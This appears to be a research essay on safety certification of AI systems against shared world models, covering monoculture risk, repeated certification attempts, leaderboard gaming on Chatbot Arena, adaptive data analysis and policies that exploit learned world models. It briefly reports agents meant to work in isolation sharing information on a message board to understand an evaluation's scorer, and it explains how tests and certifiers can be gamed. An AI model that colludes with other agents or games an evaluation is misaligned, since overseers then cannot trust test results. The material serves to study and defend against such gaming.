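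The calculation is different for an attacker, such as a hostile state, that wants to do damage and doesn't need a profit. Sharing reduces its cost of reaching one system from $20,000 with 20 certifiers to $1,000 with one.

Developers may have too little reason to consider the risk they add to other systems by using the same certifier. Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004), a blog post on the economics of computer security, explains that popular software attracts more attacks, so each new user adds to a "monoculture penalty" for everyone else. New users consider their own penalty but have no incentive to consider what they add to other people's. In the example above, an attacker makes no profit when 100 systems share one certifier. If another developer adds a 101st, the attack becomes profitable, and the other 100 bear most of the loss. The post adds that a monoculture may still be efficient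 if the benefits of compatibility outweigh the penalty.

### What a pooled audit can prevent

Sharing also lets developers pool their audit budgets, which could make flaws much more expensive to find. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 systems has $10 million for auditing, finding a flaw costs an attacker as much as the owners spent auditing that certifier, and the attacker gains $10,000 per compromised system. With ten certifiers covering 100 systems each, an attack on any one of them would cost $1 million and gain $1 million. With a single certifier, an attack would cost $10 million and gain $10 million. Sharing therefore doesn't change whether an attack is profitable, as long as the attacker's cost rises in proportion to audit spending.

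The comparison therefore depends on how much the extra money raises the cost of finding flaws. If ten times the budget makes flaws only five times as expensive to find, the attacker makes $5 million under the shared certifier. If it makes them twenty times as expensive, the attacker loses $10 million.

Pooling looks most promising where a small budget can't pay for a useful audit. A full expert audit of a Level 3 world model may be beyond any single developer's budget, and half an audit might miss the part with the error. Pooling will help less where auditors have already checked everything they can think of. If a hundred specialists didn't consider the air below a bridge, another hundred with the same training may not consider it either.

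Reliability engineers separate the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the feature that exposes several components to it. Here the root cause is that the world model lacks the physics of bridges, and the coupling factor is the certifier that the systems share. Auditing reduces root causes, and using different certifiers reduces the coupling. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that removing root causes also helps prevent independent failures, so an audit is useful even if the fleet later stops sharing a certifier.

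### The monoculture dispute in computer security

Security experts have argued about the same choice for more than twenty years. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that software monocultures were dangerous, and that Microsoft's was the most dangerous because it was the largest. The standard comparison is with the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, when one disease destroyed a crop of a single variety.

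Dan Geer later put numbers on the danger. Suppose that each computer in an organisation has a chance *x* of infection from outside, and that any infection spreads to all the others. With *y* computers, the chance that the whole organisation goes down is

1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>*y*</sup>.

In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, Geer calculated that the chance of at least one failure among 5,000 computers passes 50 per cent when the risk to each is about 1 in 7,200. The result is alarming because a single failure causes all the others. An error in a certifier works differently, since one vehicle's crash doesn't make other vehicles crash. But Geer's calculation could apply to approved systems that trust one another's messages. An attacker who discovers a flaw through one system can also use it against the rest.

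Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later found three weaknesses in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he observes that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates. The virulent Storm worm, for example, infected between 1 and 10 million of the more than a billion computers it might have reached. He also thinks that critics of monoculture understate the drawbacks of diversity, because experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two. Finally, he notes that two systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties grown in South America. He still considers monoculture dangerous but gives priority to protecting the systems already in use.

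Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, reached a similar conclusion by asking how attackers would respond. In 2007 they held a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to run nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), separates mistakes in setting up individual machines from flaws in the software itself. One setup that experts have checked should contain fewer mistakes than thousands of separate setups. Attackers would then turn to flaws in the software, to which a monoculture is especially vulnerable.

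The workshop's answer was automated diversity, which randomly changes the internal layout of each copy of a program without changing what the program does. An attack that depends on the layout may then crash a copy but fail to take control of it. Ordinary diversity gives an attacker more ways into a network where machines trust each other, because the network contains more kinds of machine. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, call a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

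Only part of this carries over to certification. A single world model built by experts could avoid many mistakes that fifty developers would make separately. But automated diversity would not fix a blind spot in that model, because changing a copy's internal layout does not change what it predicts. A thousand varied copies would all understate the risk of ice by the same amount. The workshop report acknowledges that random changes to an interface's code likewise do not help if the design itself is misguided.

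The report also points out that any successful standard creates a monoculture. If regulators required several different world models but only one safety specification, an error in that specification could still affect every approval.

### Can sharing do harm without a shock?

The arguments from computer security concern sudden failures, but a shared algorithm can also do harm in normal conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm. The evaluators make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

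Under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice is better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second therefore gains from using an independent ranking, because with a shared one it can only take the runner-up. The second condition is that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm chooses less accurately and leaves more good candidates.

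The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. The firm that hires second would then prefer its own evaluator, because it gives an independent opinion. As the algorithm improves, its accuracy eventually makes up for the lost independence, and a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the two. If both firms switched to their evaluators at that point, both would do better, because each would face a less accurate rival. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it, but both would still do better if they both used their evaluators.

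This mechanism has no obvious counterpart in certification. Approving one vehicle doesn't remove another from the pool, and no developer has to settle for a second choice. Replacing several certifiers with a more accurate shared one should reduce the expected number of false passes, as long as developers don't start designing for its errors. The theorem is therefore weak evidence against a shared certifier, though it is a good illustration of the value of a second, independent opinion.

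### Does the defence of monoculture carry over to safety?

The most systematic defence of monoculture also concerns hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) compare it with *polyculture*, in which firms use different algorithms. Critics worry that a candidate rejected by a shared algorithm will be rejected by every firm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that, with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people will be without work under either system. They accept that polyculture would lead to more hiring if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but say this is only because such a rule assumes that more jobs exist.

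A certifier applies a fixed threshold, and the total number of accidents isn't fixed. If the certifier wrongly passes 1,000 systems, no quota limits how many accidents they cause. A safe design that it wrongly rejects loses access to the whole market, and no other design has to take its place. Hedden and Raghavan concede that monoculture can exclude more people in areas without a fixed number of places, such as film awards, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Their reply to the exclusion objection therefore doesn't apply to safety certification.

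This doesn't settle the matter in favour of many certifiers, because the result depends on how a regulator uses them. Take an unsafe system that has a 10 per cent chance of passing each of five independent certifiers:

| Rule | Chance that the unsafe system gains approval |
|---|---|
| The regulator assigns one certifier | 10% |
| The developer may try all five and needs one pass | 41% |
| The system must pass all five | 1 in 100,000 |

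Polyculture is worse than monoculture under the second rule. Under the third rule it is much better at stopping unsafe systems, but a safe system with a 10 per cent chance of failing each test would fail at least one of them 41 per cent of the time. All these figures assume that the certifiers make independent errors, but separately built models may not.

Hedden and Raghavan's treatment of gaming applies better here. They discuss an earlier model in which gaming a test raises the score on that test alone, while real improvement raises every score by a smaller amount. Suppose gaming adds 10 points to one score and real improvement adds 3 points to each of five. A developer who faces one test will prefer to game it. If the regulator uses the average of five tests, gaming adds 2 points to the average and real improvement adds 3, so improvement is the better choice. But if developers can choose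 one certifier out of five, they can game that one. They may learn how through repeated certification attempts.

An **ensemble**, which combines several algorithms into one, is also Hedden and Raghavan's main answer to the complaint that monoculture wastes information. They simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates, with random errors in each firm's estimate of a candidate's quality. An ensemble that averaged all the estimates produced the best hires, followed closely by separate algorithms. A single ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse. They note that an ensemble may be too expensive in practice, since someone has to build all its parts.

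For safety, averaging can be the wrong way to combine models. Suppose one driving model has the true rate of ice on bridges, 1 in 20, and the others all use 1 in 200. With five models, the average prediction for vehicles that don't slow down is 1.4 crashes per million crossings, which is above the limit of one, so they fail. With ten models, the average is 0.95 and they pass. A rule that followed the most pessimistic model would reject them in both cases, but it would also reject a safe vehicle whenever any model overstated a danger.

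Hedden and Raghavan also argue that monoculture may make faults easier to detect, because each outcome depends directly on one algorithm. Investigators of a crash on a bridge would have only one world model to examine. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose a related approach, in which many copies of the same program watch for faults and alert each other. These advantages help once something has gone wrong. A second model can reveal an error before then, because if the two models give very different figures for ice on bridges, someone has a reason to go out and measure.

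A monoculture may explore too little, which Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling objection to it. In their model, people choose between two options and learn from what earlier people experienced. If everyone shares the same information, a run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option. Groups that do not share information are less likely to all make this mistake. The problem is smaller in hiring, because firms cannot all employ the same person and have to try others.

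A certifier does not have to approve designs it is unsure about. If its world model exaggerates a danger, the affected systems will stay off the road and never produce the data that could correct the error. Such errors may last longer than blind spots, which lead to accidents that people can investigate.

Hedden and Raghavan also count on competition to limit the damage, since a firm can gain by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooked. That incentive would be weak under compulsory certification, because a developer who paid for a better world model might learn only that its own approved vehicle was unsafe.

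### Correcting the model and renewing the certificates

Once someone finds the error about bridges, a shared world model needs only one correction. With twenty separate models, each owner would have to learn of the problem, check for it and fix it, and some might be slow. Schneier says worms do not infect every computer partly because people can develop and distribute fixes quickly.

But correcting a world model doesn't correct the systems certified against it. Every certificate in the fleet depends on the old model, so none is fully valid until the verifier has run again with the corrected one. In the bridge example, the vehicles that slow down would pass again, and those that keep their speed would fail. The certifier can't be sure which other designs will fail until it checks them. At 10 designs a week, rechecking a fleet with 1,000 different designs would take almost two years, while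 rechecking 50 would take five weeks.

In the meantime, the regulator can withdraw all the certificates and take safe systems out of service, or leave them in force and accept a known danger. A temporary restriction may be better than either. An order for all vehicles to slow down on bridges in cold weather would guard against this error with little disruption, and the certifier could then start by rechecking the designs that cross the most bridges. Such a restriction only works if the error is narrow and the systems can follow a new rule without retraining.

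A correction can also help attackers. Publishing it reveals the blind spot, so the $1 million cost of finding the flaw falls to almost nothing while many systems are still unrepaired and in use. At $10,000 per system, an attack would then be profitable even against a small part of the fleet. Keeping the correction secret would delay such attacks, but developers need the details to repair their systems.

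The corrected model may contain a new error, and if every developer adopts it on the same day, that error will reach the whole fleet too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook describes how power plants can avoid a similar problem. Staff service three pumps a month apart and test each one a month after its service, so they will probably discover a mistake made on the first pump before they can repeat it on the third. A regulator could likewise apply a corrected world model to part of the fleet first. The rest would use a model with a known error for longer, so this makes most sense when a temporary restriction already guards against the danger from that error.

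## What repeated certification attempts reveal about the certifier

A developer whose system fails certification will usually change the system and submit it again. Regulators want this, as long as the changes make the system safer. But some changes turn a fail into a pass only because the certifier is wrong about them, and the developer may not be able to tell which changes these are.

Suppose a vehicle fails certification because its predicted accident rate on icy roads is slightly too high. The maker tries a dozen changes, one of which makes the vehicle take bridges more often and valley roads less often. The world model underestimates ice on bridges, so the predicted rate falls and the vehicle passes. The engineers have unknowingly found an error in the world model and think they have made the vehicle safer.

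### How retries add up

If each redesign of an unsafe system has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>. That is about 10 per cent after 10 attempts and 63 per cent after 100.

Retries do the most damage when safe designs are hard to find. Suppose only 1 design in 100 is safe, and the certifier passes 90 per cent of safe designs and 1 per cent of unsafe ones. If each developer may submit only one design, about 1 per cent of developers get a false pass. If they all keep submitting new designs until one passes, 52 per cent get a false pass, even though the certifier is just as accurate and nobody has cheated.

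An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, considers a weaker test for whether an AI model's goals match its developers' intentions. If 1 per cent of models have such goals and are twice as likely to pass as the rest, a model that passes has only about a 2 per cent chance of having them.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. If every redesign keeps a fault that the certifier can detect, every attempt will fail. But developers may learn from their failures. If the chance of a false pass starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the chance of at least one false pass exceeds 50 per cent by the 12th attempt. With a constant 1 per cent chance, this takes 69 attempts. A developer that trains its policy using gradients from the world model gets far more guidance than one that learns only from failed attempts.

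### Developers who search together

If a regulator allowed each developer only five attempts, each developer's chance of a false pass would be limited to about 5 per cent. But 20 developers would make 100 attempts between them, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one false pass.

If the developers work separately, a false pass may stay with one company. If they all buy their route planner from the same supplier, the supplier can compare all 100 results and sell them all the version that passed. Information can also spread through published research, engineers who change jobs, and shared training data that describes approved systems. AI systems may also pool what they learn. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports METR's August 2026 finding that OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation shared information on a message board, apparently mainly to understand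 an evaluation's scorer.

### Reusing a hidden test

Statisticians have studied a similar problem, in which people keep testing new ideas on the same data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) considers an analyst who has *n* random samples from a population and wants to estimate population averages, such as a classifier's error rate.

Reusing the same samples adds little error if the analyst chooses all the questions in advance. With 10,000 samples, a standard bound limits the error to 1.4 percentage points for one question and 3.0 points for a million questions, with 95 per cent confidence.

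The problem is much harder when the analysis is adaptive, meaning each question can depend on earlier answers. The amount of data needed can then grow in proportion to the number of questions. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) notes that, in the worst case, reusing the whole dataset is no better than splitting it into a separate part for each question.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how quickly an analyst can exploit the answers. In the competition it describes, the organiser hides the correct yes-or-no labels and reports each submission's score. A contestant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and combines them by majority vote. On average, the kept sets agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 sets of guesses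 against 4,000 hidden labels produce a final score of about 61 per cent. On new data the same method would score 50 per cent, because the contestant has learned nothing about the task.

Ordinary engineering can have a similar effect. A team that tries many small changes and combines those that improve the score follows much the same procedure, although its changes usually have some real merit.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to add random noise to the answers using differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data that ensures no single sample has much influence on what the analyst sees. The analyst's later questions then can't depend much on the peculiarities of these samples, so the answers stay close to the true averages for the population. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) extended the results beyond simple averages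 to other questions, such as which option has the smallest error.

The amount of data needed for another of Dwork and colleagues' methods grows in proportion to the number of rounds of adaptation, but only logarithmically with the number of questions. A hundred designs submitted together count as one round. A regulator could therefore accept designs in batches and return all the results for a batch at once.

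### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, reports a submission's score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best.

This works because a score between 0 and 1 can improve by a fixed margin only a limited number of times, at most about 100 for a margin of 0.01, however many submissions a contestant makes. This limits how many different sequences of feedback are possible, and so how closely later submissions can fit the hidden data. The largest error in the reported best score grows no faster than (log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of hidden data points. With ordinary scoring, the voting attack can produce an error that grows like √(*k*/*n*).

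The table compares how many questions each method can answer safely as the hidden dataset grows.

| Method | Growth in safe questions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen in advance, exact answers | Exponential | The analyst can't use earlier answers |
| Adaptive questions, exact answers | Linear | Needs much more data |
| Adaptive questions, independent noise | Roughly quadratic | Less precise answers |
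| Dwork and colleagues' most powerful method | Nearly exponential | Usually takes far too much computation |
| The Ladder | Exponential | Reports only the best score so far |

Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. Under the voting attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the Ladder's scores had only a small bias, while the method used by Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, produced strongly biased scores. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest with 200 teams, the rankings barely changed, so the protection did not make the leaderboard less useful.

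However, the Ladder can overfit severely when the hidden dataset is small, according to *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016). The method also assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the amount of data needed to keep the error below a given level grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Developers that share a supplier could weaken the protection in the same way. Blum and Hardt suggest a more cautious version that tracks leaderboard ranks and doesn't rely on accounts.

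### Why these guarantees do not cover a blind spot

All these methods protect only against sampling error, the difference between a random sample and the population it comes from. Suppose a verifier estimates risk by running a vehicle through 10,000 simulated trips. The Ladder could prevent developers from fitting their vehicles to those particular trips. But its guarantee would cover only other trips simulated by the same world model, which puts too little ice on bridges. Unlimited simulations would eliminate the sampling error but would still have too little ice.

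A verifier that proves its result has no sampling error to begin with, so these methods would have nothing to correct.

The guarantees are also too coarse for strict safety limits. To keep the reported best score within 10 percentage points of the truth over 1,000 submissions, with 95 per cent confidence, Blum and Hardt's formula requires more than 40,000 test cases. A 10-point margin may be good enough for a competition, but it is far too wide for a limit of one serious crash in a million.

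The theory is still useful to a certifier that hides real-world test data. If a regulator had measured ice on thousands of randomly chosen bridges, it could use these methods to limit how quickly developers learn about the measurements. Even then, the sample would have to cover the situations that the approved systems will encounter.

### Less overfitting than researchers feared

Researchers had good reason to expect that reusing the same tests for years would cause trouble. Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on Higgs boson data in which one team tuned its parameters semi-automatically against the public scores. The team came first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the data Kaggle had held back.

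Later studies of image classifiers were more reassuring. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new images for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures that researchers had reused for years, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 per cent for a wide range of models, but newer models lost less than older ones. If repeated use of the test had caused the fall, newer models would probably have lost more.

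*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated the exercise with ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. The order of the models hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. Roelofs and colleagues found something similar for Kaggle in 2019. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), they found that public scores predicted the ranking on held-back data remarkably well.

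Blum and Hardt had already suggested that reuse might do little harm, because researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

This is good evidence that a test can still rank models reliably after people have reused it many times. It is less reassuring for a certifier with a fixed limit. If the limit were 90 per cent accuracy, a classifier that scored 93 per cent on the old images and 86 per cent on the new ones would be a false pass, even if its rank stayed the same.

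These studies also describe an earlier period. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, point out that older benchmarks usually came with a fixed training set. Benchmarks for language models often supply only the test, and developers choose their own training data, so they can prepare for a test's format and subject without seeing its questions. This need not be cheating, and it is hard to detect.

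### Strategic use of a shared ranking

The most detailed evidence of strategic testing comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

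Choosing the best of several noisy scores exaggerates a model's quality. Suppose luck in the voting gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of 10 identical copies will score about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

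LMArena, which operates the site, disputed the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* notes that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical copies overlapped, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. This would fit a standard deviation of about 5 points. Singh and colleagues' simulations are weak support for a larger figure. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another, and LMArena says that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. The bias is real, but its size depends on how many votes each version receives.

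Developers can also use private tests to learn what users ask. With three versions instead of one, Singh and colleagues increased the share of prompts they could collect from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, and the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena objects that this benchmark has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live site.

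Later work examined what happens when developers publish the extra copies. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, call each copy a lottery ticket because it gives its maker another chance of a lucky score. In their simulations, based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models rose seven or more places when their makers added a single copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes for each pair of models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) also found that such rankings are vulnerable to extra copies, strategic voting and prompting.

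Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models before the votes come in. No model can then score higher than one its developer ranked above it. A developer with two identical copies has to rank one above the other, and the lower-ranked copy can't score higher, so the developer gains almost nothing by submitting it. A regulator could similarly ask developers to choose their final design before they see any results.

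A verifier that proves a bound should give identical systems the same result, so submitting extra copies wouldn't help a developer. If the verifier relies on random simulations, a developer whose system is near the limit could get a pass just by resubmitting it.

Chen and colleagues show that competition for rank can keep developers preparing for a test indefinitely. They prove that current benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing only its own effort. Some developer can usually gain by preparing a little more and overtaking a close rival. A certifier creates less of this pressure, because one developer's pass doesn't lower another's rank, and a developer can stop preparing once its system passes.

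One proposed remedy is to tune every model on the same task-specific data before the test. In one case study, after every model had received 3,000 training steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. This tuning makes rankings fairer, but it could be harmful in certification. If the regulator tuned every vehicle to do well in a world model with too little ice on bridges, the whole fleet could end up poorly prepared for icy bridges.

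### Auditing and secrecy

Guaranteed safe AI depends on people being able to inspect the world model, as experts do when they audit a Level 3 model. But keeping a test secret slows down gaming. If the world model is public, a developer can try a million designs on its own computers and submit only the best. The regulator would see one application, so a limit on the number of attempts would do little to prevent gaming. Developers could also design systems to recognise a known test, as some carmakers did with emissions tests.

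Arena has found a partial solution. According to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its ranking code is open and it publishes some of its data, so outsiders can check the method. Developers still can't see next month's votes. A certifier could likewise publish its method and hide its test scenarios. The world model itself would be harder to publish, because an expert who can see how much ice it puts on bridges can tell where it puts too little.

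A regulator could show the world model only to appointed auditors who promise confidentiality. This would make the model harder to exploit, but fewer people would look for errors. Another option is to publish one world model and keep a second for a final check. The Alignment Forum post *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* similarly suggests that developers should hold some tests of an AI system's goals in reserve. A reserve model helps only if it doesn't have the same blind spot as the published one. Each time the regulator uses it, the results will also reveal something about it.

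Publishing the world model seems better than keeping it secret if outsiders are likely to recognise its errors and the regulator can correct them quickly. Secrecy only delays the discovery of errors, which remain dangerous in the meantime. Secrecy makes more sense for test scenarios, which are easier to replace.

### Limiting what each attempt reveals

Hidden tests gradually become less reliable as they are reused. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, a competition in AI reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. They acknowledged that this created a risk of overfitting.

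A *query limit* slows this process, but it has to cover all developers together. If 50 developers have five attempts each, and every attempt has a 1 per cent chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 92 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the regulator would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 1 in 5,000. It could do this with a stricter pass mark, but more safe systems would then fail. Five attempts may also be too few for an honest developer to correct a real fault.

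*Coarse feedback* makes it harder to learn from each attempt. If the certifier answers only "fail" until a design passes, the developer gets the same answer after every failed attempt and could have listed its designs in advance. The chance of a false pass is then at most the sum of the chances for the designs on that list. This removes the extra advantage of learning from scores, but retries remain a problem because each new design adds to the sum.

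A bare "fail" also gives an honest developer no idea what to fix. The certifier could name the type of hazard without giving figures, for example "too many accidents on ice". Engineers would then know where to look, but they wouldn't see the predicted accident rate drop slightly each time they sent the vehicle over another bridge.

*Replacing test scenarios* works well against luck. Hays and colleagues note that developers gain no selection advantage from private testing if the final ranking uses only fresh data. Arena still allows many private versions, but it marks a model's score as preliminary until enough votes have come in after release. The new material must also differ from the old. Singh and colleagues found that many of Arena's prompts were exact or near copies of prompts from earlier months.

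If the world model has a blind spot, the new scenarios have to come from outside the model. A thousand new simulated winters will contain as little ice on bridges as the old ones, and the unsafe vehicle will pass again. Measurements from real bridges could reveal the error, and the regulator could use the record of past attempts to decide where to take them. If many vehicles failed at first and passed after they began to cross more bridges, the ice figures for bridges would be a good place to start.

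## Experiments with policies trained or rated inside learned world models

Researchers can look for model exploitation by training a policy inside a learned world model and then running it in the real environment. In many of these experiments the "real" environment is a video game or a physics simulator, so failures are harmless and easy to count.

### Fireballs that never arrive

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scene from the game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained neural networks on the recordings to predict what the player would see next and whether the player would die. Then they trained a small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely inside this learned game.

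In early runs the controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form anyway, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that such tricks were easier to find because the controller could see the world model's internal state, much like a player who can read the game engine's memory.

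Their remedy was to make the learned game more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in both games:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect predicted scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game than the model predicted.

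The failure at temperature 0.10 has a different cause from the vanishing fireballs, which required a controller that had learned the right movements. At 0.10 the monsters never fire, whatever the controller does, so the controller has no reason to learn to dodge. A certifier built on this model would pass every controller, including those never trained against it.

Adding more randomness worked, but Ha and Schmidhuber needed scores from the real game to find out how much to add. Based only on scores in the learned game, 0.10 would have looked like the best setting.

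### Several models instead of one

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, studied simulated robots that learn to swim, hop or run. A physics simulator stood in for reality, and the world model was a neural network trained on data from the simulator. Their method repeatedly runs the policy in the simulator to collect data, retrains the world model, and improves the policy inside the world model.

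When a policy was trained in a single world model of the swimming robot, its predicted performance rose while its real performance fell. Stopping training early did not solve the problem, because the decision to stop relied on the same model, which tended to repeat its errors. Standard methods for preventing overfitting were also insufficient, because the policy moved toward situations with little data.

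Kurutach and colleagues replaced the single model with an ensemble of 5, 10 or 20 networks. At each simulated step, one network chosen at random predicts what happens next, so a policy that exploits one network's errors soon fails. Training continues as long as the policy improves in at least 70 per cent of the networks. Larger ensembles gave better results, especially for the more complex robots. The method needed only about a hundredth of the real data to match the best methods that use no world model.

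Using the ensemble's mean or median prediction instead did not prevent overfitting. On a two-legged running robot, real performance fell late in training, probably because an average is a single fixed model with errors a policy can learn to exploit. Averaging did well in Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, but the candidates in those simulations had not been trained to score well on the average.

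Policies also did worse when they learned from the world model's gradients than when they used the model only as a simulator. Kurutach and colleagues explain that a network trained to predict the next state need not have accurate gradients. The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relies on the same weakness. A recent survey, also called *World Models* (2026), describes gradient-based methods as efficient but more vulnerable to model errors. This is another reason for a certifier not to let developers compute gradients through its world model.

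### Short simulations from real starting points

The best evidence that exploitation is avoidable comes from Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*. They combined an ensemble with very short simulations. A task might last 1,000 steps, but their method starts from a state the robot has really visited and simulates only a few steps.

For a one-legged hopping robot, the policy's scores in the model were highly correlated with its scores in reality. Janner and colleagues concluded that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the simulations are short enough. On their other tasks, the model tended to predict lower scores than the policy achieved in reality. A four-legged robot learned as much from 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a world model learned from 3 million.

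For the hopping robot, the best schedule started with one-step simulations and slowly lengthened them to 15 steps. One-step simulations alone kept much of the benefit. Simulations of 200 steps gave worse results, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) refines the idea by adapting simulation length to how reliable the model seems in each place.

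A certifier would find this success hard to copy. Janner and colleagues kept running the current policy in reality and retraining the model on the results, so they could correct the model's errors as the policy reached them. A certifier has to use the reference world model to judge a policy before anyone runs it. A certifier also needs to predict a whole trip. When Janner and colleagues repeated one 450-step sequence of hops 1,000 times in the model, the predictions spread out until the regular hopping motion was unrecognisable.

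### Penalties for uncertainty

Sometimes researchers have a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, designed a method for this case, which is closer to certification. It trains the policy on a reduced reward,

*r*<sub>penalised</sub> = *r* − λ*u*,

where *u* is an estimate of the world model's error for the current state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

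A policy's penalised value in the model is never higher than its value in reality if *u* is at least as large as the true error for every state and action, and λ is large enough. The proof adds up, over all steps, how much the model's error at each step can change the value of everything that follows, and shows that the penalties are at least as large as this sum. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, λ = γ/(1 − γ) is enough. For γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so a possible error of 0.01 lowers the reward for that step by 0.99, almost the most a policy can earn in a step.

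A certifier needs this kind of guarantee, but it depends on an upper limit on the model's error that nobody can observe directly. Yu and colleagues proved their result for an ideal error estimate, but in practice used a rough one based on how much variation in outcomes each network in an ensemble predicts. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that later researchers tried other ensemble-based measures. These are still estimates, and the guarantee fails wherever the estimate is too low.

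MOReL, a similar method that Kidambi and colleagues published the same year, ends a simulated run as soon as uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues prefer a penalty because it lets a policy enter unfamiliar states briefly and return. A hard stop may be safer for certification, since a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty.

Caution can also limit a policy's performance. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the recordings contain it. The method is still useful outside simulations. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts it to train policies for real robots.

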